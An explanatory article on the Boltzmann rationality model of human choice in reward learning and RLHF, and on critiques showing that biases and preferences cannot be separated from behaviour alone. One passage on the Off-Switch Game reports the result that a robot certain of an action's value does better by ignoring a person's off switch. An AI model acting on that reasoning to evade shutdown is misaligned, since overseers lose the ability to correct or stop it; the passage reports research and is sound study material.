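# The Boltzmann Rationality Assumption in Reward Learning and Its Critiques

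## What does the Boltzmann rationality assumption say, and why is it used?

Boltzmann rationality is a model of human choice in which a person makes random mistakes but picks better options more often than worse ones, and the chance of picking an option grows exponentially with its value to that person. Machine learning researchers, who also call it noisy rationality, use it to infer what people want from what they do, such as which route a taxi driver takes through a city or which of two chatbot answers a reader chooses.

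Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour needs some model of how the two are related, as Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. A driver who takes the longer road may like the view, may believe that the shorter road is closed, or may have missed a turning, and an observer cannot tell which from the route alone. Most methods assume either that people choose perfectly or that they choose well with some noise.

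### The formula

A reward function assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions to represent what a person wants. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

Many actions matter mainly for what they lead to. Turning onto a motorway brings a driver nothing at that moment, but it may bring an early arrival. The formula therefore uses the action value, Q(s,a): the total reward that a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. Boltzmann rationality sets the probability of each action to

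P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The short form is P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)). The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β goes to infinity it becomes perfect.

With two options, only the gap between their values matters, and the person chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)). If the gap is 1, they choose the better option 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. For a fixed β above zero, they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. At β = 1, they choose the better option 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99.3% of the time when it is 5.

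A learner runs this calculation backwards, from choices to rewards. Suppose someone picks A over B nine times in ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so β times the gap in reward equals ln 9, about 2.2. The gap is therefore 2.2 if β is 1, and 1.1 if β is 2. Such choices determine only the product of β and the reward. They also don't determine the reward's zero point, since adding the same amount to both options doesn't change the odds.

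Many researchers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or pick a fixed value by rule of thumb, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). This is harmless if the learner only needs to rank options, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. It matters more when a learner combines several kinds of evidence, because a person may be clumsy at demonstrating a task but reliable at comparing two attempts at it. A single β then gives the demonstrations too much weight.

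### Where the rule came from

The exponential rule is older than its use in machine learning. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a positive strength, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all available options. Setting each strength to exp(βQ) gives the formula above. Luce derived his rule from an axiom that the odds between two options stay the same regardless of which other options are available. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that this derivation requires choice data from every possible set of options, which most experiments and surveys cannot supply.

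Cognitive scientists adopted the rule to explain how people understand one another's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that an observer expects others to act more or less rationally and infers their goals from their actions. They tested this "inverse planning" in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes containing three possible goals and, whenever the animation paused, rated how likely each goal was. The model computed the probability of the dot's steps under each goal with the exponential rule, then applied Bayes' rule to get the probability of each goal. The version that best matched the ratings used β = 2 and let the dot change its goal along the way. This is good evidence about how observers infer goals, at least in mazes, but not about how people themselves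 act, since the experimenters drew the dot's paths.

Early IRL assumed a demonstrator who never errs. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir dropped this assumption in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They began with a prior distribution over reward functions, gave each observed action a likelihood proportional to the exponential of its value, and computed which reward functions the evidence favoured. They noted that the result has the form of a Boltzmann distribution, which in physics gives the probability of a system's energy states at a given temperature. They chose an exponential because it makes better actions more likely and is "easy to reason with". On simulated problems with slightly suboptimal demonstrators, their method recovered rewards more accurately than the earlier IRL algorithm.

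Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exponential rule by a different argument. Many probability distributions over a driver's possible routes fit the same averages, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. They chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which builds in no preference beyond those averages. Under this distribution, the probability of a whole route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

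Applying the rule to whole routes gives different probabilities from applying it to single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. If the rule is applied to single actions, a driver is equally likely to take either road at the first fork, so the lone route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. If the rule is applied to whole routes, each has a probability of one third.

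Ziebart and colleagues tested the route-level and action-level models on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the route-level model's predictions overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model and 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The exponential rule helps to predict real behaviour, though not by much. The test could not show whether the learned costs were the drivers' true ones, because nobody knew the true costs.

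### Comparisons and chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward function fitted to people's judgements, usually choices between two outputs. RLHF applies the Boltzmann assumption through the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item i has a strength p_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a reward, this is the two-option Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

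*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) brought the model into deep learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and the sum of the rewards in a clip was its score. Training adjusted the network until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these scores, predicted the contractors' picks. A second network then learned to act in ways that earned the predicted reward. The paper compares the scores to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

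They also found that the plain formula needed adjusting, because it implies that errors vanish as the gap in reward between two clips grows. Real raters make mistakes at some constant rate, even on easy pairs. So they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95% however large the gap.

The Boltzmann form remains standard. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the canonical reward model from Bradley–Terry and calls such forms a useful approximation of human preferences. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe the Boltzmann formula as the usual link between rewards and preferences, with a β that developers typically hold fixed across annotators and comparisons.

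### One rule for many kinds of feedback

Work around the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley extended the assumption well beyond demonstrations and comparisons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed treating nearly everything a person does to a robot as a noisy choice from a set of options, many of them unstated. To use a new kind of feedback, a designer specifies what the person could have done instead and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of each option under a candidate reward function, so the robot can infer the reward from the person's choice.

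| Feedback | What the person chooses among | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, smoothly bent by that push |
| Stop command | Pressing "off" or doing nothing | Halting on the spot, or carrying on as planned |

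A stop command thus becomes a comparison in which the person preferred the robot standing still to the rest of its plan. Because every kind of feedback yields a probability of the same form, a learner can combine all the evidence by multiplying the probabilities together. However, the inference goes wrong if the designer is wrong about what else the person could have done.

Jeon and colleagues also offered a justification for the exponential. They assume that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average, and otherwise assume as little as possible about the person. The resulting maximum-entropy distribution is the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. The derivation is sound, but it depends heavily on the second assumption, which leaves out any pattern in the person's mistakes beyond the average shortfall.

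The same noisy human appears in an argument about whether machines will let people switch them off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while a person decides whether to press the switch. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure of the action's value to them, U. Being off is worth 0. A perfectly rational person stops the action only when U is negative, so waiting never costs anything. A noisy person lets it go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (Their own β runs the other way, with 0 for a rational person.)

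Suppose the robot assigns 60% probability to U = 1 and 40% to U = −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.33 if the person has β = 1, but only 0.1 if the person presses the switch at random. If the robot is instead certain that U = 1, acting is worth 1 and waiting for the same β = 1 person is worth 0.73, so the robot does better by ignoring the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. How much a machine should defer depends on its uncertainty and its estimate of the person's reliability, so a wrong model of the person leads to mistakes about when to obey. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary patterns of human irrationality, arguing that the exponential rule is typically unrealistic.

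### Why researchers keep it, and what it leaves out

The rule is attractive mainly because it tolerates mistakes. If a learner assumes that people always choose the best option, a single mistake permanently rules out the true reward function. Under the Boltzmann rule, with β = 1 and a reward gap of 1 between two options, a mistake has a probability of 27%, so it is only mild evidence against the true reward function, and later choices can outweigh it.

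The Boltzmann model is also easy to fit. Its formula is smooth, so standard optimisation methods work, and it has only one free parameter, β. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from just 20 responses for each kind of feedback, by asking people to pursue goals that the researchers already knew. Training can also take little human time. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of it. A more realistic model of the person would have to improve results enough to justify any extra difficulty.

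This works best when errors are random, because random errors fall on both sides and average out. If the β = 1 person is asked about the same pair a thousand times, the share of better choices settles near 73%, and the learner can recover the right gap from that share. A systematic bias recurs in the same direction, so it does not average out. Horter and colleagues use a well-known example from psychology. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and judge whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, though it cannot be more probable than the first. Under Boltzmann rationality, with any β above 0, the better option wins more than half of the choices. So if most people choose the wrong answer, the learner must infer that it is better, and more annotators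 making the same mistake only strengthen that inference. Lowering β does not help, because it changes the size of the inferred gap but not its direction.

Demonstrations raise the same difficulty. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A learner that assumes noisy rationality cannot represent this bias. It can only attribute the late nights and the missed deadline to chance or to what the student wanted, and chance becomes a less plausible explanation if the student does the same every term.

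A model of a person is misspecified when it doesn't match how the person really chooses. Jeon and colleagues claimed that the Boltzmann rule applies widely, but they also warned that a robot with a misspecified model of the human could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

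## Can a person's biases be told apart from their preferences?

If using the Boltzmann model can lead a learner to mistake a bias for a preference, an obvious remedy is to watch the person long enough to infer both. In a 2015 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether this would work even under ideal conditions. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, but Christiano still considered the problem wide open.

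The table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so better prediction doesn't help, and a machine that copies the table will copy the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which is why Christiano called the model of errors "the main affair". He accepted that simple error models had been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubted they would be enough for designing a city or running a company. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest real-world use of IRL they know of, which is also narrow. It learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

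### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which includes the person's biases and turns R into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). Like Christiano, they assume the observer knows this policy completely.

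For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, because p can be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Observing a person in more environments does not necessarily separate their biases from their preferences, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour in all of them whatever the reward is. The ambiguities that IRL researchers already knew about are milder. The unknown scale of the rewards is harmless, and others can be resolved by observing someone who acts optimally in enough different environments.

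The ambiguity can also lead to high regret, which is the value lost, by the true reward function, when an agent acts on a wrong one. If nothing is known about the planner, then whatever a robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. Suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap in value between the best and worst policies. The robot loses under −R whatever value it gains under R, so its regrets under the two add up to that gap, and at least one of them must be half of it or more. For example, a robot might have to either submit a student's essay or withhold it. Submitting is worth 1 if the student wants the essay in and −1 if not, and the values are reversed for withholding. Either action risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no strategy can guarantee less.

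Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, thought that adapting the bound to the paper's setting took little work and urged the authors to emphasize their result about simplicity more.

### Five explanations of a missed deadline

The student with the late paper now misses the deadline every term. The sensible explanation is that the student wants to finish on time but underestimates the work. The table lists this explanation with four others. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate.

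| Explanation | What the student wants | How the student acts on it | What a helper maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: (p, R) | To submit on time and to sleep | Plans well, but underestimates the work | Get the student to start sooner |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the same routine whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| Greedy | To do exactly what the student does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Preserve the late nights and missed deadlines |
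| Double negative | To do anything except what the student does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Break every habit the student has |
| Reversed: (−p, −R) | To miss the deadline and lose sleep | Works against these wishes, with the same misjudgement | Make sure the paper is never finished |

The planner −p treats every reward as its opposite, so −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. All five explanations predict everything the student will ever do, so observing the student for more terms will not favour one over another.

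### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't eliminate the contrived-looking explanations that make up most of the table. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A learner that favours simplicity in this sense halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit of program.

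Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces the student's whole policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. But a few short instructions are enough to turn the policy into any of the degenerate explanations. The greedy one, for example, gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. If the policy takes a million bits and each instruction takes a hundred, the degenerate explanations are within a few hundred bits of the shortest possible explanation. The reversed explanation is about as short as the sensible one, because it only requires flipping two signs. So a preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish what the student wants from the opposite.

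These results depend on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the basic instructions add at most a small constant c to the length. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but these instructions are short in ordinary programming languages.

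Given such a language, they prove that the degenerate explanations are close to the minimum length, but only conjecture that the sensible one is well above it. Their main argument is that a sensible account of a person has to quantify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree, both across and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational, so an account of someone's biases includes choices that their behaviour doesn't determine.

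The argument depends on the conjecture more than it may seem to. If the sensible explanation were the shortest by only ten bits, a simplicity prior would make it about a thousand times more probable than the next shortest, and so would pick it. Critics object that the arguments show that the sensible explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest description of the behaviour, which may also be complex because the behaviour comes from a complicated brain. The same NIPS reviewer found that the formal version of the claim in a draft of the paper relied on an unjustified assumption, though the authors' reply persuaded the reviewer that the assumption was plausible. The case for the conjecture is reasonable but informal.

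Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent explanation is still about as simple as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent explanation, which has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy explanation, whose planner is trivial.

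Rival explanations that fit every observation are a bigger problem for reward learning than for physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist could use the angel theory without losing anything, since its predictions are the same. But a machine that maximises an inferred reward function acts only on the part of the explanation that describes preferences, so it matters which explanation it uses. A commenter on the post imagined a machine that observes someone drinking coffee and avoiding heroin. The machine could conclude that drinking the coffee is a mistake, or that avoiding heroin is. Both conclusions can fit the behaviour perfectly, but they would lead the machine to help the person in very different ways.

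### Asking people, or looking inside them

People also talk about their mistakes, and the student may say, "I should have started sooner." Speech is behaviour too, so a complete table of what the student would do already includes this remark. It seems to favour the sensible explanation, but it is evidence about the student's wants only if the observer assumes that people are sincere and roughly right about themselves.

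Researchers can use experiments to check more carefully which choices people consider mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck paid people to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke those axioms, many people revised them to fit when given the chance. This is good evidence that they saw the original choices as mistakes. But an observer must still decide to trust the revised choice over the original. Armstrong and Mindermann point to older experiments in which hearing an argument for one answer changed some people's minds about what was rational.

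Examining how a person makes decisions may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the tens. Her action is the same in both cases, although her reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's confidence. But they would first have to work out what each part of the procedure represents, because the parts of a brain are not labelled.

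### The assumption that Boltzmann rationality supplies

People judge one another's wants and failings every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond favouring simple explanations. They call these normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as rational or desirable that cannot be learned by observing behaviour.

Boltzmann rationality removes the ambiguity between biases and preferences by fixing the planner (the rule that turns preferences into choices) in advance. Even the requirement that β be positive is needed to rule out some explanations. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. With β = 1, tea is worth 1 more to them than coffee. With β = −1, the formula gives the same 73% if coffee is worth 1 more and the person tends to pick what they like less. Almost everyone would reject the second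 explanation, but the choices fit both equally well. A researcher who gives up Boltzmann rationality therefore has to replace it with another assumption.

Economists facing the same problem had found that the replacement assumption can be modest. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) discuss the worry that mistakes become a free parameter that can explain anything. Suppose that after six heads in a row, a person bets on tails even though a winning bet on heads is more likely to pay out. They may enjoy betting on a change, or they may commit the gambler's fallacy of believing that tails is due. If we assume only that how much they value money doesn't depend on how the coin lands, we can infer the error from the bet.

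Knowing the error then helps to reveal preferences. Suppose the same person, after six heads, asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and asks for the reverse after six tails. Both times they attach blueberries to the outcome they think is more likely, so they like blueberries more. Köszegi and Rabin add that standard economics needs such premises too. Even if people are perfectly rational, the choices of someone who always picks cake over a painful death don't rule out that they prefer death when it is imposed without a choice. Nobody believes this, but they reject it for reasons other than the choices observed.

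The post *normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple normative assumption can lead a machine learner to a reasonable reward function. Finding out how well such an assumption works in practice requires experiments.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues ran such an experiment. Instead of choosing a bias in advance, they trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner and then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, so they tried two further assumptions, each with its own method:

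- The learner knows the true rewards for some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards of the others.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The learner first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

The tasks were randomly generated 14×14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. The method with known rewards used 7,000 of these to train the planner, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. All the demonstrators were programs. One was optimal, five were biased, and six were copies of these with Boltzmann noise added. Of the five biased programs, two overvalued immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident.

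The score was the reward that an optimal agent would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average over all 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal demonstrator with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
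| Learned planner, started near optimality | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learned planner, without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner in place of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. Without the near-optimal start, the learner earned almost no reward. Yet it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version with that start and 62% for the one with known rewards. This is the failure Christiano described, in which a more accurate model of behaviour gives a worse account of what the demonstrator wants.

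Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed, because a neural network plans only approximately. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1 and the method with known rewards scored 86.9, and they concluded that this loss dwarfed the benefit of learning the bias. That conclusion depends on the demonstrator. The exact planner averaged about 96 on the six demonstrators without noise but only 48 on the six with it, which is why its overall average is below those of the learned planners. (For the near-optimal start with an optimal demonstrator, the paper's text gives 86.2, but its full results give 88.5 for joint training. The 86.2 belongs to a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn.)

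Bias was also less of an obstacle in the grids. A biased demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square has shown where it is, and a learner can score well by going there and staying. People's biases may hide more of their preferences than the demonstrators' biases did.

Rohin Shah, the lead author, began the project suspecting that the impossibility theorem was like other "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, which are true but seldom matter in practice. After the experiment, he still expected the theorem to be a problem only in theory, although he doubted that this method would be the solution. The results partly support him, since a fairly weak assumption was enough to recover useful rewards. But the learner failed almost completely without one, and nobody has shown that an equally weak assumption is enough for real people.

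### Later choices of assumption

Later researchers have mostly accepted the theorem and looked for better assumptions. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) divide the description of a decision-maker into normative parts, which the analyst fixes, and descriptive parts, which the analyst estimates from data. An analyst studying doctors could fix the doctors' goals and then estimate how flexible their decisions are or how biased their beliefs are. Jarrett and colleagues object to neural-network planners such as Shah's because nobody can tell from the network what the bias is. Their approach gives each bias a named parameter, but it can find only the kinds of bias the analyst thought to include.

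In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) focus on biases in what a person pays attention to. They inferred the attention strategies of simulated drivers in real traffic scenes taken from the Waymo Open Dataset. This setting is much more realistic than a grid, although the drivers were not human.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop the assumption that the person is already close to optimal. Their example is a film viewer who is still finding out which genres they like. An observer who assumes only that the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best by guessing whatever the viewer chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much the viewer values the other options, since a viewer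 who has settled on thrillers may give no further sign of whether they like comedies almost as much or far less.

If the viewer instead follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and increasingly accurate estimates of what they like, the observer can recover the full rewards once their total is fixed. Such a viewer never stops making mistakes, and picks a close second more often than a distant one. The observer can then work out the gaps between rewards from how often the viewer picks each option, but only if the viewer's mistakes follow the exponential rule.

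## How wrong do learned rewards become when people are biased?

Suppose someone wants to save part of their pay each month but gives in and spends it 80% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that spending is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to them than saving. As with the question about Linda, the learner would still rank spending above saving with any other positive β.

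More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose it starts with equal odds on two possibilities, that spending is better by 1 or that saving is better by 1. After ten months with eight lapses, the odds in favour of spending are about 400 to 1. After twenty months with sixteen lapses, they are about 160,000 to 1. A machine that maximised this reward function would spend the money every month. This would leave the person worse off than no help, because on their own they saved in one month out of five.

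*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is an early demonstration of this kind of reversal. Its simulated people use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly they favour the present. If k = 1 and each step is a day, such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

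In one test, a simulated diner went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59, only slightly above chance, that the diner preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred the opposite preference and treated the café visit as noise.

The route someone takes can reveal more than where they end up. In another example, the diner sets off towards the café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the shop was closer to the start. Someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone to the closer branch. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier trips to the café, then asked them to explain routes like this one. Participants found temptation the most plausible explanation.

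### When ignoring behaviour works better

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage for a range of biases. They started from the Bellman update, a standard calculation of how good each situation is for someone who plans ahead:

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of situation s. For each action a, the update takes each situation s′ that might come next, adds the immediate reward r to the value of s′, and weights the total by the probability P of reaching s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s) then becomes the value of the best action, and the update repeats until the values settle. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the update.

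| Part of the update | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Favour better actions without always picking the best | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Treat likely outcomes as more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Make good outcomes more likely | Optimism |
| Rewards | Count losses more heavily than gains | Loss aversion |
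| Adding present and future rewards | Attend to the most intense moment instead of the total | Extremal bias |
| Discounting | Lower γ, or look only a few steps ahead | Myopia |

The experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. Simulated people acted for up to 30 steps, and the learner used Bayes' rule to work out which reward function they had. Its score depended on the probability it gave the true one. A learner that ignored the behaviour and treated all candidates as equally likely would give the true one a probability of 1/64.

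Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10, could give a worse score than ignoring them. This happens when the learner misreads the behaviour and assigns high probability to a wrong reward function, leaving less for the true one. In one example, a small grid has one reward near the bottom and another near the top. A person who looks only four steps ahead heads for the bottom reward because the top one is beyond their horizon. A learner that assumes the person considered both rewards concludes that the bottom one can't be much smaller than the top one.

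When the learner knew the bias, however, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting in which the learner, given enough data, learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This happens because rational people who want different things often act the same way.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function they had, so the learner found out almost nothing about it from watching them. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, while the rest merged. Watching these three-step drivers gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the reward function.

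Random noise can help for a similar reason. Perfectly rational people always choose the option they like best, but Boltzmann-rational people sometimes choose one they like less. As with the film viewer, how often they do so shows how much they prefer the better option.

In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues had found only a limited benefit in 2019 when a neural network had to learn the bias. Chan and colleagues gave the learner the right model from the start, so their results show how much such a model can help but not how to obtain one. They also used only simulated people, because scoring a learner on real people requires knowing what those people want.

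### Can a better β make up for the bias?

A learner with β = 10 treats almost every choice as deliberate, so overconfidence may explain part of the damage Chan and colleagues found. In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting β to the person would help. They simulated people with myopia, extremal bias or optimism and compared three learners. One assumed β = 1, one fitted β to the person's behaviour on tasks with known rewards, and one had an exact model of the bias.

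Fitting β lowered regret for people with myopia and extremal bias. It made little difference for optimists, and regret rose as their optimism became more extreme. The learner with the exact model often did much better than the one with the fitted β.

Ghosal and colleagues traced the difference to how much the best-fitting β varied between goals. For myopic people, it was similar whatever they wanted, so a value fitted on known goals also worked for new ones. For optimists it varied more, and at some extreme settings no reward function made the Boltzmann rule fit their behaviour well. The rule fit the behaviour of extremely myopic people closely, but about equally well under every reward function, so the learner couldn't tell which was right.

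Suppose researchers fit β for the person who wants to save, using tasks where they know this preference and the person still spends 80% of the time. The best-fitting non-negative β is 0, which makes the learner ignore the person's choices. This is safer than inferring that the person prefers to spend, but the learner still doesn't learn that they prefer to save.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits their choices as well as any other at every β, so a low estimate only leaves the learner less certain than it could be. If the person does make mistakes, a high estimate makes each one strong evidence against the true reward function. When two options differ in reward by 1, the probability of choosing the worse one is 27% at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 10. A single mistake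 can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function when the learner has seen only a few choices.

Underestimating β can do harm, though. In another simulation, people were reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1), and the learner decided which kind of feedback to request. When it assumed β = 1 for both, its requests were less useful.

Ghosal and colleagues then ran a small study with seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions, with slippery controls that made demonstrating difficult. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth. The learner inferred rewards from demonstrations more accurately with the fitted β than with β = 1, and fitting helped most when the learner could choose which feedback to request. It made little difference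 for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about systematic bias, since slippery controls probably cause more clumsiness than temptation or false belief.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved that either can happen.

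Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded angles, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, except at those angles. The overall difference in behaviour can be arbitrarily small, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias would have to fall on exactly the angles in the data.

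Their positive result requires people to respond to rewards in a regular way, a condition known as strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never causes them to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour, on average over the situations the person encounters, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D therefore halves the bound on the error. Many natural biases seem to satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

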